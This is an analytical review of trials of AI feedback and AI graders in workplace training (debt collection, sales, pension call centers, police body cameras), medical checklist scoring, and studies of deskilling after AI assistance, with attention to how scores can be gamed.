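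Specific advice seems to have helped in Oakland, where officers could remember and use five plain habits. It did not help the health system's employees, who mostly didn't read it. The police studies also had an easier target, because they largely measured the behavior instructors had taught, whereas phishing tests kept changing the bait. When police researchers measured more distant goals, such as residents' trust or the use of force, they usually found less change.

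AI practice software could supply some of what the phishing lessons lacked, because a trainee has to speak to finish the exercise and can repeat it every week. Some police departments have also used AI to score officers' real encounters. Neither method guarantees practice in the difficult part of the job.

### What a high score tells a firm

A high quiz score shows that the trainee knew the answers that day, assuming she took the quiz herself. That assumption can fail even among professionals, as regulators have penalized audit firms over cheating on exams. Guo's *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement* studies those firms' later audits. A high score in a simulated call is better evidence, because the trainee had to produce the explanation instead of picking it from a list. But she knew that software was listening, and she had no commission to lose by being frank with a simulated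 client.

A low score is usually more informative. Someone who tries to give a required disclosure correctly and can't will probably not manage it with an impatient customer on the line. A firm can reasonably use a pass mark to keep unprepared staff off the phones, as long as the AI grader is accurate and managers are not under pressure to pass people who should fail. But passing doesn't show that someone will comply. The results described here include no comparison of the later conduct of high and low scorers, so there is no good basis for treating a score of 98 as a sign of more honest selling than a score of 85.

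Scores are even weaker evidence that the course itself worked. A firm would first need to know how staff who had not taken the course behaved. At UC San Diego Health, that comparison reduced the apparent benefit to 1.7 percentage points.

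## Workplace trials of AI feedback on speech

Several employers have let researchers study the effects of software that comments on how staff talk to the public. The staff were salespeople, debt collectors, American police officers and people who answered questions about pensions, and the feedback was on their real conversations at work. None of the studies was designed to test required disclosures, but they do show whether people speak differently after an AI grader assesses them, and some also show whether anything else changed.

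As in the FeedbackWriter trial, a gain is weaker evidence if the grader that gave the advice also measured the result. Money collected and customer ratings are measured independently of the grader, so they are better evidence that people learned something, though not necessarily that they complied with a rule.

### Debt collectors and false labels

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at a large financial company in Asia, given the pseudonym Omega Corp. The company lends customers an average of $2,000, mostly for things like phones and furniture, and its call center chases payments that are more than 15 days late. The company randomly divided 265 new collectors into four groups for a month. Each collector made 100 calls a day to debtors whom the system assigned at random.

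An AI system transcribed the calls and measured how closely the collector's words matched scripts that the company regarded as best practice. It flagged mistakes, such as poor persuasion, vague information and insults, and recommended a script to replace each one. Six experienced managers did the same job for the other half of the collectors. All the collectors received a daily email in the same format, and both the AI and the managers reviewed only five calls per collector each day.

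The company also varied what it told collectors about the source of their feedback. Of those who got the AI's feedback, it told about half that the feedback came from AI and the rest that it came from a manager. It did the same with the managers' feedback. The table shows how much the average collector brought in per day, in local currency. The month before, the average had been 9,541, or about $1,360.

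| Who wrote the feedback | Collector told "AI" | Collector told "manager" |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

On average, collectors who received the AI's feedback brought in 12.9 percent more than those who received a manager's. Collectors who believed AI had written their feedback brought in 5.4 percent less than those who believed a manager had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

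The highest figure in the table comes from people the company had misled. For a firm that tells its staff the truth, the figures are 11,212 with AI and 10,489 with managers, a gain of 6.9 percent, or about $100 a day for each collector. That is still large, but only about half the headline gain.

The amount collected is good evidence that collectors learned something useful to the company, because the AI did not decide who paid. Following a script more closely raises the amount only if the script works on debtors. The other measure of learning is weaker. Tong and colleagues counted the mistakes flagged in the first week that no longer appeared in the fourth, which came to about 16 per collector with AI feedback and 6 with managers' feedback. But the AI flagged about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for the managers, so collectors with AI feedback had more to correct. In each group,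 the source of the feedback also determined whether a mistake had gone.

Even the amount of money collected is limited evidence, because debt collection law exists to protect debtors. Collectors can bring in more by being clear and polite, but also by frightening people or rushing them past their right to dispute the debt. The AI treated insults as mistakes, which gives debtors some protection, but the trial's outcomes concern the company and its collectors, so they cannot show how debtors fared.

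The exact percentages also deserve some caution. The source of the feedback, the previous month's performance and a few background facts together explain 96 percent of the variation in what collectors brought in, a remarkably close fit for work that depends on whether strangers answer the phone and can afford to pay. A similar experiment at another company would be valuable.

### What happens when staff know it is AI

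Labeling feedback as AI-generated hurt performance even when managers had written it. Collectors who received managers' feedback labeled as AI did 4.7 percent worse than those who received it with the correct label. The quality of the advice cannot explain the difference, since the same managers wrote it for both groups.

In a survey after the trial, collectors who had been told that their feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues think that both reactions made the collectors learn less. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers randomized what collectors were told about the source of the feedback, not their trust or worry. The company had no plans to replace these collectors, but they had little reason to be sure of that during their probation.

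Among collectors who received the AI's feedback, those who knew its source corrected about 14 mistakes, while those who thought a manager had written it corrected about 18. This is some evidence against the worry that people will try harder to please a grader once they know it is a machine. But these emails listed mistakes and did not set a pass mark, whereas the applicants in Goergen and colleagues' studies, who presented themselves as more analytical for an AI assessor, were trying to be selected.

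The loss was clear only among collectors who had been at the company for three months or less. Among those who had been there for four to seven months, the researchers could not distinguish it from zero, though each of these groups was small. Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to experienced staff and managers' feedback to beginners. Most firms want to do the opposite, because beginners need the most practice and managers' time is expensive.

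Collectors at Omega had never had AI feedback before, and many people have become much more used to AI since 2021. The 5.4 percent loss may therefore be smaller today, though it could be larger in jobs where people now have better reasons to fear replacement.

### Which sales staff gain

An average can also hide large differences between people. *Coaching Sales Agents?*, by Luo, Qin and colleagues, summarizes three experiments at two financial technology companies. Two of the researchers also worked on the Omega study. In the largest comparison of AI with human coaches, the companies randomly assigned 429 sales agents to one or the other. The AI coach analyzed agents' conversations with customers and gave the agents feedback directly.

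Agents in the middle of the sales rankings gained the most from having an AI coach instead of a human one, while those at the top and bottom gained little. The weakest agents received more feedback than they could absorb, and the strongest were the most averse to taking advice from software.

The researchers then tried to solve both problems. With 100 low-ranked agents, they limited how much feedback the AI gave, and performance improved substantially. With another 451 agents from the top and bottom of the rankings, they compared an AI coach, a human coach and a combination in which managers passed on the AI's feedback. Both groups did best with the combination, and the low-ranked agents gained more from it.

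Compliance software often lists everything a trainee missed, which may be the worst format for the trainees who miss the most. A firm could show two or three corrections at a time, but it would then have to decide which mistakes matter. If the software picks the items worth the most points, its choices will reflect any faults in the rubric's weights. Omega's recruits still improved on average with about 24 mistakes flagged in each email, though some may have been overwhelmed.

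Sales, like debt payments, are independent of the grader because customers decide whether to buy. But sales are an even poorer guide to compliance than debt payments, since the Indian insurance agents who steered customers to high-commission policies would have scored very well on sales.

### Trainers who see what agents do not

Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a large European asset manager that tried something close to the combination that worked best for Luo and colleagues. Its call center mostly handles questions about pensions, and its agents already had individual sessions with a trainer every two weeks on average. Before each session, the trainer picked three calls and wrote a report on them. Both trainers and agents said in interviews that these calls were often unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about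 the choice.

The new tool was a classifier that labeled every call using categories the company had set in advance. The labels covered the topic, the agent's style of speech, and how long the agent spent talking, silent or away from the line. Only trainers could see the results directly, and they decided what to tell the agents.

The company gave the tool to the trainers of two teams in May 2023 and two more in July. A fifth team served as the comparison and started using it in November, after the study ended. The data cover 147 agents and 187,839 calls. By the researchers' preferred estimate, calls became about 60 seconds shorter, a 9 percent drop from the earlier average of 636 seconds. Their other estimates ranged from 57 to 92 seconds.

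Agents with up to four months' experience saved the most time, 131 seconds per call, compared with 41 for the others. Newer agents spent less time with customers on hold while they looked things up or asked a colleague. Most of their improvement was on the topics each of them had previously found hardest, as we would expect if the trainers were using the data to find gaps in knowledge.

Beginners therefore gained most here, whereas at Omega the AI label put off beginners in particular. This may be because a familiar trainer delivered the advice in this trial. The agents knew that AI was involved, since some trainers showed them charts of their progress, so the company did not have to deceive anyone to get this result.

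The evidence is weaker than the number of calls suggests. The company did not randomize the teams, though it said it had no particular purpose in choosing their order. Each team had its own trainer, so the study compares four trainers who received the tool with one who did not. Nearly three-quarters of the comparison team were veterans who no longer took the standard training. The result was similar when the researchers excluded these veterans, and when they compared the May teams with the July teams before the July teams had the tool.

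Agents can't easily shorten calls by choosing approved words, but they can by explaining less. They had a reason to do so, because the company's target was less than 600 seconds per call both before and after the change. Customer ratings rose by 0.44 from an average of 8.23, which offers some reassurance, but the result was borderline and customers rated only about 7 percent of calls. The study did not measure whether callers received correct and complete answers.

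### Hedge words

Fouarge and colleagues also examined filler words such as "um", diminutives such as "info", and hedge words such as "maybe" and "I think", all of which they consider poor style. They argue that hedge words signal uncertainty and may undermine the customer's confidence.

Among agents with at least five months' experience, the share of calls that contained a hedge word fell by 4.4 percentage points, from 42 percent. The estimate for newer agents was similar but too imprecise to rule out chance.

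Some of this fall could be a side effect of shorter calls, because an agent who talks for less time has fewer chances to say "maybe". Suppose hedge words occur at random at a steady rate. The share of calls that contain at least one is then:

P = 1 − e^(−r × t)

Here r is the number of hedge words per minute and t is how many minutes the agent speaks. If P is 42 percent, r × t is 0.545. These agents' speaking time fell by 9 percent, which lowers r × t to 0.496 and P to 39 percent. On these assumptions, about two-thirds of the fall would have happened without any change in how the agents talked. Counting hedge words per minute would avoid this problem.

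Fouarge and colleagues interpret changes in style as a cause of shorter calls. They find that these changes account for more than half of the time that experienced agents saved by talking less. But their adjustment would give a similar result if shorter calls had simply given agents less time to use the words that indicate style.

Even a real fall in hedging can be good or bad for the caller. These invented examples show three ways an agent might drop a hedge.

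| Before | After | Effect on the caller |
|---|---|---|
| "I think your payments start in June." | The agent checks the record and says, "Your payments start in June." | A guess becomes a fact |
| "I think your payments start in June." | Without checking, the agent says, "Your payments start in June." | A guess now sounds like a fact |
| "Maybe your pension will rise next year, but that depends on the fund." | "Your pension will rise next year." | An uncertain increase sounds like a promise |

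A count of hedge words improves equally in all three cases. "I think" usually expresses the speaker's own doubt, which an agent can often remove by looking something up. "Maybe" can describe uncertainty that training cannot remove, such as how a fund will perform next year. The study gives only "maybe" and "I think" as examples, so it is unclear whether the classifier also counted "may" and "could".

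Many calls to a pension company concern facts that the agent can check, so discouraging hedges there may be sensible. An agent who learns the answer has less need to hedge, and the newer agents' shorter hold times suggest that some did learn. The same style score would be risky in sales, because it would reward a broker for dropping every "could" and "maybe" when she describes a fund, and she would drift towards the promissory statements that FINRA's rule forbids.

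Customers in this study did not seem to mind hedging. In the researchers' supplementary analysis, agents' use of hedge words had no relation to customers' satisfaction ratings. Filler words were associated with slightly higher ratings, and only diminutives with lower ones. The experienced agents, whose hedging fell most clearly, received no better ratings afterward. Satisfaction is an imperfect test, since a caller may be satisfied with a confident answer that turns out to be wrong.

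### Police officers in Aurora and Richland County

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026), published in *Criminology*, contains two randomized trials of Truleo. NPR reported on the study in 2024, before it was published. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward.

Adams described the trial's design to Asher in the podcast episode *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*. Truleo gave a high rating for explanations, a low one for threats, insults or profanity, and a standard one for ordinary professional work. Some officers saw their previous day's grades on a dashboard. For others, a supervisor received the information and discussed it with them. A control group carried on as usual.

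In Aurora, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 percent among 220 officers over six months, according to a summary of the research obtained by The Denver Post (*Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*). In Richland County, Adams told Asher, deputies used up to about 80 percent more explanatory language. The journal article calls the findings "mixed but positive" because poor conduct decreased in Aurora, while very good conduct increased in Richland County.

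Adams and colleagues suggest that the setting shaped the results. Aurora's police were under a *consent decree*, a legal agreement to reform under outside supervision, so officers may have been especially anxious to avoid bad marks. Richland County had no such oversight. With only two agencies, other differences between them could explain the pattern just as well.

Officers increased their explanations more when they saw their own grades, but their bad language fell more when the grades went through a supervisor. A supervisor can discipline an officer for swearing, but explaining a traffic stop well probably depends more on the officer's own motivation. An insurer might likewise send flagged breaches to a supervisor and let agents review their explanations in private.

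The software that supplied the feedback also appears to have measured the improvement. This matters less for bad language, because officers seldom need to insult anyone, software can detect most swearing, and an officer who stops swearing at drivers has done what the public wants. The rise in explanations is harder to interpret, because officers could also earn credit by padding what they said past 25 words.

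Researchers could use Truleo's transcripts to test whether officers were padding their explanations to reach the threshold. If they were, many explanations should be just over 25 words after the feedback began, with no similar cluster in the control group. If officers were simply explaining more, the lengths should be spread more evenly. Adams doesn't describe such a test in the interview, though he told reporters in 2024 that some officers admitted playing by the software's rules.

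Researchers could also have tested whether the change in Aurora lasted. The city let its one-year, $250,000 contract with Truleo end a few months after the trial, but officers still wore cameras, so researchers could have rated their language again once nobody was receiving grades. Without that check, the 57 percent fall shows only how officers spoke while the software was in use, and real compliance would have to continue without it.

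### A smaller trial in Arizona

Michael White and Aili Malm of Arizona State University led a trial of the same software in Arizona. White described it in *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, from the charitable funder Arnold Ventures. Truleo automatically emailed officers when it rated an encounter as highly professional, or when they stayed calm with an angry person. White said the officers were "acutely aware" of what they could say to earn these emails.

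White regarded this as good news, because research suggests that encounters escalate less often when officers listen and communicate. But the benefit depends on officers giving drivers useful reasons, and a long enough stock sentence might trigger the same email. It is hard to tell from interviews which officers are doing, because an officer who uses a stock sentence may sincerely describe it as explaining more.

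*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* describes a trial in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, which together have just under 100 officers. The researchers randomly assigned officers to use Truleo or not for six months, then compared the groups on Truleo's ratings, use of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations.

In both departments, officers who used Truleo were more likely to receive its highest professionalism rating, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the two departments. The combined result was not always significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

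Researchers make this correction because each extra test is another chance to be fooled by luck. If a program has no effect and the researchers test six independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26

One strict remedy is to divide the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests, so that each of the six results needs a p-value below about 0.8 percent. The Arizona researchers also analyzed the two departments separately and tried several models, which increases the chance of a false positive.

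The software's ratings changed too little to be sure of, and use of force may have fallen. If officers had only learned to game the software, its ratings should have risen sharply while use of force stayed the same. But fewer than 100 officers would use force only rarely in six months, so a handful of incidents could account for the apparent drop. The larger Virginia Beach trial of de-escalation training found better communication and no reduction in force.

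Arnold Ventures paid for the Arizona trial and has also funded Truleo. This does not make the findings wrong, and the modest results suggest that the researchers weren't simply promoting the product. Arnold Ventures also supported *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by legal scholars, which recommends independent testing of the software's claimed benefits.

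Another part of the Arizona project covers a state police agency. Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology* describes the plan, which includes Truleo's ratings of how grateful or uncooperative members of the public were. The software would still produce these ratings, but an officer can't improve them just by talking for longer. The closest equivalent in a sales call would be to score what the customer says.

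### Can software measure its own success?

One defense of the police results is that the software's ratings may be accurate enough to trust. *Artificial intelligence in police research* tested this by running an AI program on body-camera videos from an earlier trial of de-escalation training. Trained observers had already rated the videos. Darwin (2026) reports in *Research Brief*, a monthly summary of policing studies, that the AI broadly reproduced the trial's findings, but urges caution because outsiders can't easily inspect how the program works.

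This is useful support for AI as a measuring tool. But the AI rated those officers' videos only afterward, so the result, like those of the essay-grading studies, cannot show whether scores stay accurate once people have adapted to them. Officers in Aurora, Richland County and Arizona had months to adapt.

The five studies differ in how far their outcomes depended on the grader.

| Study | Who received the feedback | Results scored by the grader | Results from another source |
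|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, debt collection | Collectors, by daily email | More flagged mistakes corrected | 12.9% more money collected |
| Luo and colleagues, sales | Agents, or managers who passed it on | Not described | Better sales, mainly in the middle ranks |
| Fouarge and colleagues, pension calls | Trainers only | Fewer hedge and filler words | Calls about 9% shorter; ratings slightly higher |
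| Adams and colleagues, police | Officers or their supervisors | Less abusive language in Aurora; more explanation in Richland County | Not described |
| Arizona trial, police | Officers, with flags for supervisors | More high ratings, not significant | Possibly less use of force |

AI feedback can clearly change what people say at work, sometimes within a month. The financial studies also show that it can improve results the grader does not control, so at least some of the changes in wording have a real effect. But most of those results are ones the employer cares about. The experiments provide good evidence that the feedback helps firms collect more money or handle calls faster, and almost none on whether debtors understood their rights or pension callers received correct answers, which is what the regulator wants to know.

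Some of the apparent successes could also be gaming. If Omega's best-practice scripts had included a misleading threat about what happens to people who don't pay, collectors who followed the scripts more closely would have received fewer corrections and probably collected more money, so both the grader's measure and the independent one would have improved. Omega's scripts may have been entirely proper, but the trial's results would look much the same either way unless someone who knew the law had also listened to a sample of the calls.

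## What happens to human judgment

The workplace trials measured what staff said, how much money they brought in and how long their calls lasted, but none measured *judgment*, the ability to notice when a script does not fit the case and to act on the rule's purpose. Suppose a woman calling about a Medicare plan mentions that the state pays her premiums. She may also have Medicaid, which could make her eligible for special plans that the agent's script leaves out. An agent with judgment would ask about it, but an agent who thanks her and goes on to the next required statement may also get full marks.

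No published study appears to have tested whether training with an AI grader makes people better or worse at judging regulated communication. The concern that it weakens their judgment rests on four plausible mechanisms. Most of the evidence for them comes from medical exams and from experiments in which AI helps people do a task.

### Four ways a grader could weaken judgment

Trainees who know what earns points may attend only to the scored items. A trainee listening for her next cue, for example, may miss a remark about premiums. Teachers in high-stakes testing systems dropped untested topics, but they did so deliberately, whereas the trainee would simply fail to notice the remark. Nobody appears to have measured what graded trainees overlook on a call.

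*The trainee relies on prompts.* Some practice tools tick off required phrases as the trainee speaks, and others list the missing ones afterward. A trainee who has always had such a list may never learn to check her own calls. This mechanism has the most evidence, though all of it concerns AI that assists people rather than grades them.

An agent who scores 100 can easily conclude that the call was fine and that any harm to the customer is the fault of whoever wrote the rubric. The evidence for this is thin. Moral licensing after a disclosure is a related effect, and some employees in the ETH Zurich phishing study felt safer after a training page that did not make them safer, but neither finding involved a score.

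*Unusual cases drop out of practice.* A rubric used for every call tends to contain only items that fit every call, and simulated customers present only the situations that somebody thought to include. No study seems to have counted how often odd cases appear in AI-graded practice. Firms could fix this problem fairly easily, because software can produce rare cases on demand. If a situation arises in one call in 500, an agent has an 82 percent chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of not meeting it in her first hundred real calls. In a simulator, she could practice it five times in one morning. But the rubric would also have to give her credit for noticing what is unusual about the case.

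### Checklists and experienced doctors

Medical schools have argued for decades about scoring by checklist, a method much like a compliance rubric. In an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), candidates move through timed stations, many with an actor playing a patient. An examiner scores each performance with a checklist of things the candidate should do, an overall rating, or both.

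Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) made the best-known criticism of the checklists in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. They compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practicing family doctors, who each interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients for 15 minutes. The practicing doctors got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores.

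A likely reason is that experienced doctors form an idea of the problem early and ask only what would confirm it or rule it out, while a student who works through every standard question earns every point. But the practicing doctors were not significantly better at reaching the diagnosis, so examiners may have been rewarding an assured manner as well as skill.

Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked for something better to count. They videotaped interviews by three groups of the same kinds and sizes and coded every utterance. Questions made up 76 percent of what the students said and 67 percent of what the practicing doctors said. The rest included information, expressions of empathy and summaries, which they thought exams should credit. But only the pattern of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and they concluded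 that the signs of expertise were subtle and "not amenable to counting and classification". Unlike a tally, a language model can take account of the order and purpose of questions, so a modern AI grader might do better, but its rubric would have to cover them.

Later comparisons are more favorable to checklists. In 2019 Wood and Pugh, of the University of Ottawa, pointed out that the case against checklists rested mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They looked at 27 stations from three exams taken by doctors in their first four years of training in internal medicine. Only one station had overall ratings that rose with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally.

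That seriously challenges the general claim, but even the most senior of these candidates were still in training, whereas the low scores in 1999 came from practicing doctors. Checklists may measure people's progress well in their first years and then stop giving credit for what they learn next. If the same holds for sales calls, a checklist would suit new hires better than veterans.

The design of the checklist matters too. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound, a checklist with five-point scales instead of the usual yes-or-no items separated levels of expertise as well as an overall rating did. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on physical exams in which items that help distinguish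 rival diagnoses gave more generalizable scores than lists of everything a doctor might do. The equivalent item for a Medicare call is whether the agent found out if the caller's doctors accept the plan. A firm would learn very little from checking whether the agent thanked the caller.

Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, defend modern checklists that group related steps, give partial credit and weight important items more heavily. A student who measures blood pressure to within 5 percent gets full credit, and one within 10 percent gets some. When they rescored a final-year exam with simple weights, eight candidates (3 percent) got a different decision on whether they had to sit a second set of stations. If about a tenth of candidates are near the pass mark, that is roughly 30 percent of the people for whom the scoring matters most. The weighted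 scores were also slightly more reliable.

Checklists did worse in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 people on a certified course. Checklist scores correlated at only 0.19 with examiners' overall ratings and not significantly with a knowledge test. The overall ratings did little better, correlating at 0.27 with the knowledge test.

Two scoring methods can agree closely overall and still differ on who fails. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) studied an exam in Rwanda that 36 final-year medical students took at 15 stations. Their total scores on the checklist and the overall ratings had a correlation of 0.92, but no student failed a station by the checklist, while six of the 540 performances failed by the overall ratings.

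The same examiner gave both scores at each station, which probably raised the agreement between them, and no third measure established whether the six students deserved to fail. Inexperienced examiners are also known to use overall ratings less consistently, and a good first impression can color the rest of the assessment. Still, a regulated firm worries mainly about rare, serious failures, and a report based on checklists would have missed those six.

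The medical evidence applies only partly to insurance calls. A doctor who skips a routine question may be using her expertise, but a veteran insurance agent who skips the Medicare disclaimer has broken a rule, however well she understands the caller, and should lose those points. The lesson from the medical exams applies to the rest of the rubric. For example, an agent may have a list of eight questions to ask about the caller's needs and learn from the second answer that five of them don't apply.

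### After the help stops

Experiments on AI assistance instead measure how people perform when they have to work alone again. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high school students access to GPT-4 while they practiced math. Some had an ordinary chatbot, and others had a tutor version designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers. The students then worked without AI, and the researchers compared them with students who had never had it.

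In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance, then quizzed them. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports a similar experiment with beginning programmers, who were tested again a week later.

| Study and type of help | While AI was available | Later, without AI |
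|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Grades 48% higher | Grades 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor with safeguards | Grades 127% higher | Most of the harm avoided |
| Shen and Tamkin, coding assistant | About two minutes faster, not significant | Quiz average 50%, against 67% |
| *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators*, code generator | 1.8 times the correctness | About the same; slightly better after a week, not significant |

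Students with the tutor did far better than anyone else on practice problems, but the tutor seems to have improved their own ability little or not at all. A firm that judged the tutor by practice scores would have greatly overrated it.

The result on developers is striking because Anthropic, which published it, sells coding assistants. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a person needs most when checking an AI's work. *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, a news report in The Decoder, adds that developers without AI ran into more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped them grasp its main ideas. Developers who used the AI for conceptual questions did better than those who had it write the code.

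How people use AI help seems to matter as much as whether they have it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles in which AI was available only in the second phase. Participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final phase, though some may have asked because they were already struggling. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly reports that, across experiments, help often raises immediate performance while unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on the design. It adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

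All of these people were beginners at the task, but a study of colonoscopies suggests that experts may be affected too. Doctors use colonoscopies to find *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their performance is the share of patients in whom they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

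The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after, on days when they worked without it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But the two periods also differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the study had no data on how long they took. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, although such software usually raises the detection rate by about 8 points. Perhaps the doctors had lost some skill and the software made up for part of the loss, but a change in patients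 or workload would produce the same pattern. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

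If the effect is real, it seems to have appeared too quickly to be explained by lost knowledge, since these doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This explanation would fit the worries about prompts and responsibility, but the study did not test it. They cite as support an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths, which also bears on the worry about attention.

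### Helping is different from grading

None of these studies tested AI graders. The chatbot, the coding assistant and the colonoscopy software all did part of the task while the person worked. An AI grader normally scores a simulated call after the trainee has handled it alone, so she has already had to find her own words and make her own mistakes. If developers learned more without AI because they had to deal with errors, AI-graded practice should help, since trainees make errors and then learn about them. The 17 percent fall in math grades is therefore not evidence that AI graders harm staff.

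The experiments are relevant when the grader does some of the trainee's thinking. Omega's system gave debt collectors a replacement script for each mistake, which is closer to the ordinary chatbot than to the tutor that gave hints. A tool that ticks off phrases in real time helps the trainee during the conversation. Every grader also completely takes over the task of deciding whether the call went well. On a real call, there may be nobody to tell the agent that the customer sounded unsure, so she needs to judge that herself. Trainees could practice this by rating their own calls before they see the score.

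Advice can also change what people believe. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people judged whether sets of faces looked happier or sadder on average. They leaned slightly towards "sad", and an AI trained on their answers leaned further. New participants who saw the AI's answers gradually gave more "sad" answers of their own. In another experiment, people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate.

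This experiment is the closest to grading, because the AI supplied a verdict and people absorbed it. A trainee whose grader keeps marking "could" and "maybe" as weak style might start to hear honest uncertainty as incompetence, while a grader with good standards might teach her to notice a misleading promise. But participants saw the AI's answer to a question they were also answering, whereas a trainee sees a verdict on her own conduct, with her pay or pride at stake. That could strengthen the effect or lead her to dismiss the grader as unfair.

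### When practice builds good intuition

The case for AI graders rests on the widely accepted idea that repeated practice with quick feedback builds skill. A supervisor who listens to a few calls a month gives little of either. Medicine has good precedents. *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization*, a review of ways to assess doctors who insert tubes into large veins, cites studies that link simulation training to better performance and patient outcomes. *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation* notes that many researchers have reported better patient outcomes after rigorous simulation training.

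Patients' outcomes are a much better test than a score, so this strongly supports practice in general. But the steps for putting in a tube are largely the same each time, which makes that task more like reading the Medicare disclaimer at the right moment than noticing that a caller may have Medicaid.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) explain how to tell which skills practice will build. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. Fire commanders can meet both conditions, but stock pickers generally cannot. They also agreed that a person's confidence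 is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

AI-graded practice is well suited to teaching trainees to predict their scores, because similar words earn similar points, results arrive in seconds, and a trainee can try fifty times. She will probably develop a quick and confident sense of what the grader rewards. Whether she also learns to sense what a customer needs depends on whether the feedback concerns the customer or only the rubric.

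Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands in between. He had plenty of practice, and his predictions kept coming true. An adviser whose grader rewards smooth, brisk explanations could be misled in a similar but milder way. Her scores would rise as her clients asked fewer questions, and she would take their silence as a sign that they understood.

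When an adviser must say a prescribed sentence, meeting the rubric is nearly the same as achieving the outcome. But whether a client understood an annuity may not become clear until four years later, when she needs the money and learns what it costs to withdraw it. The adviser may have changed jobs by then, and practice graded from transcripts cannot provide that feedback.

The fair comparison, though, is with the feedback staff get without a grader. A salesperson finds out quickly and reliably whether the client bought. Over a few years, that feedback builds intuition for closing sales, including sales the client will regret. A grader with a mediocre rubric might still teach an adviser better instincts than commission does. But she would also keep getting feedback from sales, and nobody has measured which of the two shapes her judgment more.

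### Vendors and critics of scripts

Companies that sell simulations accept that this work depends on judgment. ReflexAI's *Training Sales and Service in Regulated Financial Services*, a marketing article, calls it "a judgment problem, not a memorization problem". In one of its examples, a customer calls to dispute a fee and then says something that suggests fraud. In another, a prospect asks how an account might do in a market downturn, and the employee has to address the person's actual worry without implying a guarantee. These are good cases to practice, and a simulator that includes them would address the worry about unusual calls.

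The article recommends more ordinary feedback, with a platform that can flag a missed disclosure or a badly handled escalation. Checking for a disclosure mostly tests memory. Grading an escalation can test judgment if the rubric covers whether the employee recognized the problem, not just whether she transferred the call within two minutes. The article also promises "compliance muscle memory", which is useful for a disclaimer but may be the wrong habit for a caller who doesn't fit the script. Its main figure is a reduction of up to 60 percent in the time staff take to become competent, but the article doesn't define competence.

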